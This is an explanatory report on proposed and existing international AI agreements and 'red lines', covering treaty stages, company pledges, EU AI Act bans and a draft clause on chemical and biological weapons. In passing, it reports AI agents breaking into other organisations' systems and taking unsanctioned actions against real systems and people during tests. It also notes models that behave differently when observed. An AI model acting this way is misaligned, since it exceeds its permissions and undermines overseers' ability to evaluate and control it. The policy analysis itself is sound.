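# Model treaties for advanced AI and the red lines they would enact

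## What an international AI treaty is, and what exists so far

An international AI treaty would be a written agreement in which states accept legal duties to one another concerning the development or use of artificial intelligence. Some treaties set up an organisation, some commit governments to shared principles, and some forbid a practice outright, as the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 does. Since 2025 a growing campaign has called for a treaty of the last sort, which would prohibit a small number of AI practices in all circumstances. The campaign's supporters call each such prohibition a red line. As of December 2026 no treaty of this kind is in force. The first binding text that governments negotiated on AI comes from the Council of Europe. It contains no outright ban and still needs ratifications.

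Draft treaties and commentary on them rely on three technical terms. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Superintelligence means AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication, and developers measure training computation in FLOP. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

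### How a treaty comes to bind

States make treaties in stages and can stop at any of them. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the general rules. The Council of Europe's AI convention is a useful example because it has gone through most of the stages. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union.

Negotiators first agree on a treaty's text. Adoption then settles the wording but does not oblige anyone to comply. A Council of Europe committee worked on the text of its AI treaty from June 2022 to March 2024, and the organisation's Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024 (European Commission, 2025). Alain Berset, the Council of Europe's secretary general, lists the United States, Canada, Japan, Mexico and Argentina among the participants in the negotiation, with companies, academics and civil society groups as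 observers.

The next step is signature. Ten signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, signed on 5 September 2024, according to the list of parties in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Signing is mostly a statement of intent, but it has one legal effect under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention: a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it ratifies or makes clear that it will not.

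Ratification is the decisive step, in which a state declares to the others that it accepts a treaty's obligations. Many constitutions require the government to ask parliament first. A US president, for example, needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present. The European Parliament consented to the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The EU then ratified it on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial session in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

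Even a ratified treaty may bind no one yet, because negotiators usually set a threshold that must be met before it enters into force, so that early ratifiers don't carry the obligations alone. Once the threshold is met, the states that have ratified become state parties. They must perform the treaty in good faith and cannot use domestic law to excuse a breach. States that don't join have no obligations under it. This last rule matters a great deal for AI because the United States holds about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to findings by the UN's scientific panel on AI cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). A treaty joined by every country except these two would leave roughly nine tenths of that computing power uncovered.

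The last stage is national law. A treaty binds states, but companies train most frontier models, so a state party has to turn its treaty obligations into rules that its own companies must obey. A court or a rival government will later read those obligations closely. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a legal analysis, applies the Vienna Convention's rule on interpretation, which starts from the ordinary meaning of a treaty's terms. If a drafter leaves a term like "AI system" or "human control" undefined, interpreters have to start from an ordinary meaning that is far from settled.

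### Declarations, pledges and model treaties

Governments also sign documents that create no legal duty. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. A government that ignores such a declaration may face criticism, but no other state can hold it legally responsible. Sometimes states adopt a declaration because they could not agree on a treaty. In the early 2000s, the UN General Assembly set out to draft a convention against human cloning, but its members could not agree on how much to forbid. In 2005 it adopted a non-binding declaration instead, with 84 states in favour and 34 opposed.

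A company pledge is even less like a treaty. It puts no obligation on any state, and the company can usually rewrite it when circumstances change. If the company breaks its pledge, it risks its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit from customers or investors who say it misled them.

A model treaty has no legal force either, though it is written like a real one. Outsiders such as lawyers, scientists or campaign groups draft some or all of the articles a treaty would need, to give negotiators a starting point. Drafting also exposes problems that are easy to miss in a slogan, because anyone who writes "states shall prohibit X" soon has to define X and decide who investigates a suspected breach. Nuclear disarmament gives a fair idea of what to expect from a model treaty. In 1997 three non-governmental networks published a Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, and Costa Rica circulated it at the United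 Nations. Twenty years later, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which is much shorter than the model. The model may have helped to keep the idea of a ban alive, but it did not persuade the states that mattered most, those with nuclear weapons, and none of them has joined the treaty.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's treaty is a framework convention meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It covers activities in the lifecycle of an AI system that could interfere with any of these. The text published by the Council of the EU (2024) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. This definition covers both spam filters and frontier models. The convention has no separate tier for the most capable systems and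 no compute threshold in FLOP.

Its duties apply most strongly to public authorities and to private actors working for them. For other private actors, each party can either apply the convention's principles directly or take other measures that serve the same purpose. A committee of PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, regretted that the draft did not treat public and private actors equally. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Norway has since declared that it will apply the principles to private actors, and the EU that it will do so through its AI Act, while Ukraine has opted for other measures. The difference in treatment matters for red lines because private companies build most of the systems that worry the campaigners.

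Two further features keep the convention well short of a red-lines treaty. First, it excludes national defence and does not oblige parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security, so it does not cover military cyber operations. Second, it bans nothing itself, but requires each party to assess whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, and a party may conclude that none do. Parties report on what they have done to a conference of the parties, and there are no inspectors.

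The convention is not in force. It will take effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which begins once five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. In October 2026 the Dutch register showed 21 signatures and one ratification, the EU's. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. At least four more signatories must therefore ratify, including at least three member states. Fifteen of the signatories are member states, among them the United Kingdom, Switzerland and San Marino. If four signatories meeting these conditions had ratified on 5 December 2026, the convention would have entered into force on 1 April 2027.

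### The Seoul commitments and the White House accord

Companies have moved faster than states, on terms they chose themselves. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, had accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

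On paper, that last promise is stronger than anything in the Council of Europe convention, since keeping it could mean that a company stops work on a model. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them. The commitments don't set up a common inspector or any penalty.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is the newest of these instruments. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Pressure on the administration had grown after OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Trump posted the document, a page of text and a page of signatures, on his social network. The fullest account of its contents comes from Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'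 Safety Accord*. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should put four layers of control in place:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that tests whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
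- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of the above and sees that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly on standards, and they accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

One clause comes close to a red line. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the companies said they would work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Because the clause is limited to unintended actions, it does not cover deliberate attacks, such as a model breaking into a network on its operator's instructions. Mahmood (2026) criticizes this gap in *The AI accord leaves weapons out* and adds that nothing in the document legally compels the signatories to act.

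Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says that with the accord, Washington formally adopted industry self-regulation as its response to the safety failures. Opinions differed among those present. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

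In practice, the companies check their own compliance, with help from auditors they hire. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, a sharply critical commentary, that no public authority receives the audit reports or can impose a sanction. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, spoke of "consequences" for a company that broke the agreement, but did not name any. Trump suggested a ten-person board to oversee the industry, but did not specify its members, powers or timetable. The external audit is still a real addition to the Seoul model, at least if the companies let auditors see enough to find fault. A treaty would have to require that the findings go to someone outside the company.

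The accord's title could mislead readers. On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and according to Görgen the order defines the new term exactly as existing law defines AI. The accord therefore concerns present-day frontier models and has no special provision for superintelligence in the sense of AI that far outstrips humans.

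### The Global Call and its deadline

People were calling for something firmer a year before the executives signed. On 22 September 2025 Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a high-level UN meeting in New York. The French Center for AI Safety, the think tank The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, had convened it. At the launch, its backers included more than 200 individuals, among them ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers, and more than 70 organisations, according to the campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The campaign now claims over 300 individuals and 90 organisations on its website.

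The individual signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer; and Andrew Yao, a Chinese computer scientist. Zhipu AI signed as a company under its new name, Z.ai. None of the six companies behind the White House accord is on the list of organisations.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers offered examples of red lines but no treaty text. They endorsed no particular prohibition, leaving that choice to scientists and diplomats, which probably helped them gather signatures.

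The natural place to take up the request was the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in 2025 and which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states could take part, alongside companies, researchers and civil society. UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* (2026) lists red lines among the priorities for states to discuss, along with safety, capacity and transparency. But the Dialogue is a forum for discussion, not a treaty conference, and the preparations had already shown that participants saw its purpose differently. More than 1,500 written submissions came in beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group consulted that ranked capacity-building (helping poorer countries build and use AI) first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The United States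 sent a White House adviser who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The UN's scientific panel presented its first report but made no policy recommendations, because its co-chairs, including Ressa, thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

At a later meeting on the summer's summits, several attendees nonetheless described Geneva as a partial success, and more than one saw it as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract. The Dialogue's mandate provides for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, five months after the Call's deadline.

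China has pursued its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it. Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation.

The UN's language grew more urgent in the autumn. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council on 7 September that governments should agree on red lines and set up independent verification of AI safety, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026). A week later he wrote to states and AI developers to warn of "unprecedented risks", CNA's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) reports. Türk does not have the power to convene a treaty conference.

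The most concrete step came from Singapore, whose foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety at the General Assembly's annual debate in late September. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he thought it was too late to ask for a pause and wanted institutions that could set safeguards and standards. The proposal includes common rules, shared testing standards and possibly a new international body, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). Balakrishnan called loss of control over AI agents "a very real risk" and cited the agreements on the law of the sea and on climate change as precedents, in remarks carried by IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026).

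Those precedents suggest that a framework convention could lead to a binding red line on AI, but only after many years. Such a convention typically sets general aims and creates a standing forum, leaving binding obligations to later protocols. States signed the UN climate convention in 1992, but its first binding emissions targets, in the Kyoto Protocol, took effect only in 2005. The law of the sea convention took nine years to negotiate and another twelve to enter into force.

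With less than four weeks of 2026 left, the Global Call's deadline is not being met. There is no international agreement on AI red lines, let alone one with working enforcement, and Singapore's convention is still a proposal. Fifteen months was always a short time to agree on a treaty. The Council of Europe's convention, which contains no bans and provides for no inspectors, is still not in force four and a half years after its drafting began. States can move much faster after a shock. They adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, and it was in force a month later. However, that convention only required states to warn one another, not to give anything up.

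## What makes a prohibition a red line

The Global Call for AI Red Lines defines red lines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours "deemed too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". Its organisers ask governments for red lines without endorsing any particular one. A state that accepts a red line gives up the right to argue later that crossing it was worthwhile in a particular case. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, traces the idea to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, whose parties judged certain risks intolerable and prohibited them instead of managing them.

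A red line can still have limits. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention promise never under any circumstances to develop chemical weapons, yet their factories handle many of the same toxic chemicals. This is allowed because the convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose and excludes chemicals meant for industry, medicine or protection. Negotiators set those limits in advance for every party. A red line rules out exemptions granted afterwards to a party with a good enough reason.

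Other kinds of rule can resemble a red line. A risk threshold marks the point at which a developer should add safeguards. Under the Seoul commitments, a severe risk is intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", so a company that reaches the threshold can strengthen the model's safeguards and continue. A licensing condition permits an activity once someone with authority has approved it. One of the Global Call's examples is close to this, since it would let AI systems replicate or improve themselves with "explicit human authorization". A general principle, such as fairness, guides conduct but doesn't define a point at which an inspector could declare a breach.

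Governments already use this whole range of forms, sometimes for a single risk. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) collects 127 prohibitions from the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions without a frontier developer. The documents it covers on loss of control over AI include four with different thresholds and triggers. Ethics guidelines in the United Arab Emirates rule out systems that autonomously hurt or deceive people, while India's guidelines require human approval for critical autonomous actions. An assessment framework in New South Wales deals with kill switches and limits on self-replication, and the EU's Code of Practice sets conditions under which a developer must not proceed.

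### What a prohibition can attach to

What a treaty forbids largely determines when anyone could discover a breach. Campaigners usually divide red lines into two groups. Use red lines restrict what people and organisations may do with an AI system, and behaviour red lines restrict what the system itself may do or be able to do. Finding evidence that a system has done something is quite different from finding evidence that it can. Some drafts also restrict the inputs to training, and these restrictions fit neither group.

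A ban on a use of AI might forbid a city government from giving its residents social scores. The evidence of a violation is ordinary evidence of human conduct, such as contracts, deployment records and testimony from people who lost a benefit. It appears once the use has begun, and often only after harm. The same model can remain legal for others to use.

A red line can prohibit a behaviour, meaning something the system does, regardless of who asked for it. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* gives the example of an AI agent that spies through webcams to help with a user's legitimate request. The breach would appear in logs from testing or operation. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers reported that agents had taken unsanctioned actions against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute alone counted nineteen such events in ten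 evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. Testing can therefore expose a behaviour before release, though here the agents had already affected outsiders. A test that finds no breach is weaker evidence. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* records a warning from experts at the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and the rule of law, that some models act differently when they detect that they are being observed.

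A ban on a capability covers any system that can do the forbidden thing, even if nobody has asked it to. Evaluators can look for the capability after training and before release, earlier than they could under a ban on use. But the ban takes the system away from people with good reasons to use it. A system can also cross the line after approval, because users often extend a released model's capabilities by connecting it to new tools or prompting it more cleverly.

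Inputs leave the earliest evidence, because a large training run needs chips and electricity that outsiders can count before the model exists. Some draft treaties therefore rely on computation limits. However, computation is only a proxy for the danger. The Athens participants pointed out that more efficient algorithms could produce the same capability with much less computation.

Existing law concentrates on uses. Of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues collected, 90 forbid a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome, meaning a harmful result however it came about. About half of the bans on use are binding law, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities. None of the 127 sets a capability threshold at which it takes effect, and 56% do not indicate who would notice a breach.

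Absolute prohibitions are the least likely to specify how violations will be detected, and 27 of the 39 name no means of detection. Schwab and colleagues explain that absolute bans tend to appear in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints and ordinary policing, while conditional bans appear in regulatory regimes that already have supervisors. Their survey excludes the United States, China, and all defence and national security law, so it may miss rules on weapons and cyberattacks. Still, treaty drafters will find few well-tested absolute bans in national law to copy.

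### Three criteria and three lists

The World Economic Forum article proposes that a good red line should have clarity, obvious unacceptability and universality. Clarity means that the forbidden behaviour is well defined and measurable. Obvious unacceptability means that a violation does severe harm and most people would condemn it. Universality means that the red line applies in the same way across contexts, countries and times. These are the movement's own standards, since the article's contributors include Stuart Russell, who founded the Berkeley centre that helped convene the Global Call. The contributors concede that several of their own examples don't meet these standards. For instance, what counts as defamation or discrimination varies between legal systems.

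Clarity is the hardest of the three to achieve. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests that drafters first describe conduct that is definitely acceptable and conduct that is definitely not, then work through the cases in between until little doubt remains. The article applies this method to "power-seeking" and defines it as an action that gives an AI system substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future. That definition would probably cover an agent that installs a useful program, so drafters would need to work through more cases. Self-replication is easier to define because copying is an identifiable event.

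The same article would require developers to prove in advance that their systems will not cross a line, and concedes that for many current language models "probably they cannot". It defends the requirement by comparison with nuclear regulators, who also set the level of safety first and leave engineers to find a way of reaching it. The reasoning is consistent, but governments would notice that the requirement, taken literally, halts the release of those models. Negotiators would very likely weaken it to a requirement that systems pass specified tests.

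Participants interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) observed that the more precisely a red line is defined, the less closely it matches the risk that prompted it. A limit on a benchmark score is easy to check, but a developer can stay below it and still build something dangerous. One former researcher at a frontier laboratory called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A treaty may have to accept some crudeness, because rivals are unlikely to trust a rule that each applies by its own judgement.

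The table compares the Global Call's examples with two other lists. The first comes from the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which scientists from China and the West agreed on at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing in March 2024. The second comes from a closed session of the Athens Roundtable in London in December 2025, where 76 experts from 16 countries discussed possible red lines but did not adopt any by consensus.

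| Practice | Global Call for AI Red Lines | IDAIS, Beijing | The Future Society, Athens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Named as a risk; the lines discussed concern hidden communication and access to data |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | Yes | Yes | Self-improvement; replication only named as a risk |
| Systems that humans cannot shut down | Yes | No | Named as a risk |
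| Deceiving overseers, gaining power | No | Yes | Partly: secret coordination, access to money and computing |
| AI control of nuclear launch | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mass or political surveillance | Yes | No | Yes |
| Child sexual abuse material | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mass manipulation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Posing as a human | Yes | No | No |
| Control of critical infrastructure | Only as a target of attack | No | Yes |
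| Criminal sentences decided by AI | No | No | Yes |

All three lists include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and self-improvement in some form. The Global Call's organisers say the same six domains came up independently across their own workshops. However, these sources are not fully independent, because The Future Society co-led the Call and also ran the Athens session, and the Call cites the scientists' consensus for its line on self-replication. The Beijing list is better evidence of common ground between rivals, because Chinese scientists helped to write it. It is shorter partly because it covers only what AI systems should not do or be able to do, and has no red lines on how people use them.

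Even where the lists cover the same subject, their wording differs enough that a model could violate one and comply with another. Suppose a chatbot gives a beginner a clear explanation of weapons chemistry already found in libraries. The Athens wording forbids any response with information that can assist a malicious actor, so the chatbot violates it. The Beijing wording covers only help that would "substantially increase" someone's ability to design a weapon, so the chatbot probably complies. The Global Call uses the word "facilitate", which could be read to include or exclude the chatbot's explanation.

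Child sexual abuse material and nuclear launch come closest to meeting all three criteria. Participants in Athens pointed out that companies already use AI to train and improve other AI, so self-improvement is not obviously unacceptable. Mass surveillance does not meet the universality criterion in practice. All 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation against it, but some still do it. The Beijing line on power-seeking depends on the word "unduly", which nobody can measure. Help with weapons of mass destruction is almost universally condemned, but the prohibition lacks clarity.

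The campaigners' priorities also differ from what legislators have enacted. Schwab and colleagues found that the Call's six domains cover 43% of existing prohibitions and the Athens domains 54%. Most of the difference comes from surveillance and justice, where the EU has binding bans. The whole sample contained only one prohibition on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none on offensive cyber capability.

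### Human control of nuclear launch

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Global Call for AI Red Lines cites this as a red line that the two rivals have already accepted. It fits in a single sentence, and its importance is easy to see. It also required little of either government, because neither had announced any plan to automate the decision, though a state that feared losing its leaders in a first strike might want automatic retaliation.

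The affirmation is a political statement, not a treaty, and only two of the nine nuclear-armed states made it. It also covers less than the campaign's wording, which would forbid delegating "critical command-and-control decisions" as well as launch authority. The difference matters because AI can influence a launch decision without making it. Suppose an early-warning system rates an attack as certain and recommends a response, and the president has six minutes to decide. If the president gives the order, a human has formally kept control. The Future Society reports that the Athens participants called this problem "rubber-stamping" and thought it would always be hard to verify whether the human had exercised judgement.

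The nuclear red line is clearly worded, but it is not easy to measure whether a state has crossed it, and the evidence would be inside some of that state's most secret systems. The line is valuable mainly because it shows that the United States and China can put the words "human control" in a joint commitment. It is much weaker evidence that they would accept a prohibition on something they wanted.

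### How the EU drafts a ban

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known set of enacted AI bans. The first eight bans have applied since February 2025. They cover harmful manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring, predicting crimes from profiling alone, untargeted scraping of facial images, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, using biometric data to sort people by sensitive traits, and live facial recognition by police in public places.

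Almost every one of these prohibitions has qualifiers. To prove unlawful manipulation, an authority must show that a system used subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques and materially distorted someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also show that the person made a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that this caused or was reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The prohibition is more detailed than a simple ban on "manipulative AI" so that advertisers know what they may do and courts know what to look for.

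Some of the bans also have exceptions. Emotion recognition at work is lawful for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition to search for missing people and trafficking victims, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes, normally with prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. Under the strict definition, the ban on police use of live facial recognition is closer to a licensing condition than a red line. According to Schwab and colleagues, 90% of the EU prohibitions they mapped are conditional. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

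The newest ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, prohibits AI systems that produce sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The first part of the text, reproduced in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), applies to "realistic" images, video or audio of an "identifiable natural person" made without that person's "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent", so it does not cover a cartoon of an invented character. The part on child sexual abuse material applies regardless of consent and uses the definition in an existing EU directive. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

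Michael McNamara, who helped to steer the law through the European Parliament, called this "an outright ban" on nudification apps, as quoted in the European Parliament's *AI Act*. That is true of purpose-built apps, but general image generators are treated differently. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) divides the political deal into three parts: selling a system made for the purpose, selling one without reasonable safety measures against it, and using a system to create the material. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) explains that providers need adequate technical safeguards, such as abuse detection. If a user gets round adequate safeguards, the user is in breach but the provider may not be.

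For most companies, then, the ban amounts to a duty to take precautions. That may be the only workable rule for general-purpose systems, since no developer can guarantee that a model will never produce a given image. But the rule leaves "reasonable" and "adequate" open to interpretation, and the Commission's guidelines are still in draft. The consultation on them closes on 8 January 2027, five weeks after the ban took effect, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

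### Drafting a clause on weapons of mass destruction

"No AI that facilitates weapons of mass destruction" fairly summarizes the aim of all three lists, but it would fail as a treaty article because it does not identify who must do what. The World Economic Forum contributors noted another difficulty: what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and existing knowledge.

It is better to limit a red line on weapons to chemical and biological weapons and take the definitions from the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions, which forbid these weapons to every party. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear arms, and those states use advanced computing to maintain them. A red line that included nuclear weapons would need an exception for those five and would no longer bind every party equally.

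The actor bound by a treaty has to be a state, although companies own most of the relevant models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, covers both by having each party promise not to carry out the forbidden activity itself and to prohibit and prevent it within its jurisdiction.

Making a system available to others is a better act to prohibit than "facilitate" or "develop". "Facilitate" is too vague, and "develop" may be too early, since a developer often learns what a model can do only after training it. Making a system available has a date and a responsible party, and evaluators can run tests beforehand. It also covers publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which nobody can take back afterwards.

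The most useful source on the remaining choices is *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written by a temporary group of 15 experts for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. It describes an experiment in which researchers adjusted a commercial drug-discovery model and it generated tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted toxicity, some related to known warfare agents. The group also warns that current controls may not cover thousands of possible relatives of known agents. A prohibition defined by purpose would include these chemicals, which a list of named chemicals would miss. The group adds that people can misuse AI tools by accident, through ignorance or too much trust in the output. This is another reason to regulate what developers make available and not only what users intend.

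The clause also needs a baseline against which to measure added help. If the baseline is last year's AI models, each new model adds only a little, so none crosses the line even when the combined increase over several years is large. The baseline should therefore be people with the same training and time who have textbooks and internet search but no AI assistant. The drawback is that a new model could breach the clause merely by matching one that is already public.

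The obvious test is an uplift study, which compares people working with and without AI. Governments have barely begun to require such studies. Schwab and colleagues found human uplift testing in only two documents in their sample, one from the EU and one from the UK's AI Security Institute. The workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* criticises the usual phrase, "meaningful uplift", because it has no numbers attached and nobody can enforce it consistently.

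Choosing the numbers is hard. Let p0 be the share of people who complete a task without AI and p1 the share who complete it with AI. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, a trial needs roughly 7.84 × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / (p1 − p0)² people in each group. If AI raises success at a difficult task from 1% to 4%, a trial would need about 420 people per group to detect the increase, which could matter a great deal if many people tried the task. Detecting a rise from 40% to 60% takes only about 95 per group. Evaluators would therefore prefer easier tasks that each represent a single step of the difficult one. These tasks must also be harmless substitutes, because evaluators cannot ask volunteers to make a nerve agent. Experts would then disagree about how well success at the substitutes predicts success at the real task.

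The OPCW experts give a good reason for a prohibition to include an exception. They recommend that the organisation's own staff explore AI tools that look for new ways to make known chemical warfare agents, especially from uncontrolled chemicals, so that inspectors can prepare. A total ban would forbid this defensive work. An exception for anyone with a "protective purpose" would be far too wide, because any weapons programme can claim one. Limiting the exception to named people and declared sites is safer.

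With these choices made, the slogan turns into something like this:

1. Each State Party shall not make available, and shall prohibit and prevent any person under its jurisdiction or control from making available, an AI system that provides prohibited assistance.
2. A system provides prohibited assistance if, in the tests in the Annex, it raises the success rate of any listed group of users, on tasks representing the development or production of a chemical or biological weapon, by more than the margin in the Annex. The comparison group shall have equal training and time, and published sources, but no AI assistant.
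3. Before anyone makes a covered system available, an evaluator independent of the developer shall test it, both with its safeguards working and after a serious attempt to defeat them.
4. A State Party may authorise access for named persons at declared facilities, for medical, protective or verification work, and shall report each authorisation to the treaty body.

The groups listed in the Annex must include specialists, because the adjusted drug-discovery model would give a beginner little help but could save a trained chemist months. The tests should include the tools that users can realistically get, because a chatbot might pass the tests by itself and fail once a user connects it to a remote automated laboratory. The OPCW experts say this combination could in principle let someone make complex molecules without touching any equipment. The Annex must also define a "covered system", perhaps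 by training computation, though that would leave out small specialised chemistry models like the one in the experiment.

The clause contains a numerical margin, but unlike with an ordinary risk threshold, a developer whose system exceeds it cannot justify release by pointing to the system's benefits. The developer may still change the system and submit it again.

The Global Call suggests that the OPCW's work on misuse could form the basis of emerging red lines. The experts did not propose a prohibition, but they recommended warning signs that national authorities could watch for, such as unusual patterns of queries, anonymous access to sensitive tools, and the purchase of toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason. This work would help most with a ban on use, because the signs may reveal a dangerous user but don't settle whether a model was fit for release.

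### The objection that the lines are neither red nor clear

In 2025 a critic raised a more basic complaint in an online forum exchange with one of the Call's organisers. The critic took a red line to mean an identifiable threshold that triggers drastic action when crossed, and argued that almost none of the campaign's examples fitted. Governments already used AI for mass surveillance, many AI systems already posed as humans, and models arguably gave some help with weapons of mass destruction. Scores on self-replication tests kept rising with no natural stopping point. The critic invented similar lines, including a ban on AI systems that threaten the jobs of a large part of the population, and asked how the campaign's lines differed. The critic predicted that people had signed with very different prohibitions in mind and would disagree once someone had to choose.

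The organiser replied that the Call was only a first step. Including a specific line would probably have made the campaign fail, and the core team was unsure about the wording and thought some versions would do more harm than good. The organiser accepted that grey areas were a problem, but said a threshold could be useful even if it was arbitrary. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants use a maximum probability of catastrophe, such as one in 10,000 per year, and making it ten times higher or lower would matter little. A technical body could set such figures for AI and revise them as the science improves.

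The critic was largely right about clarity, as the word "facilitate" shows. The complaint that some lines have already been crossed is weaker. It would defeat a tripwire, which is useless once crossed, but the campaign defines a red line as a prohibition, and states often prohibit things that already exist. When the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, some of its parties held large stocks of the weapons it banned, and the Global Call for AI Red Lines notes that more than 72,000 tonnes have since been destroyed. But the convention set deadlines and procedures for destruction, and the campaign's examples include no such transition for systems already in use.

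The invented red lines are also easier to tell apart from the real ones than the critic suggested. Many societies tolerate job losses from new technology for the sake of cheaper goods, so such losses are not obviously unacceptable, whereas almost no government defends biological weapons. The World Economic Forum's second criterion therefore separates the two cases, even though both are vague.

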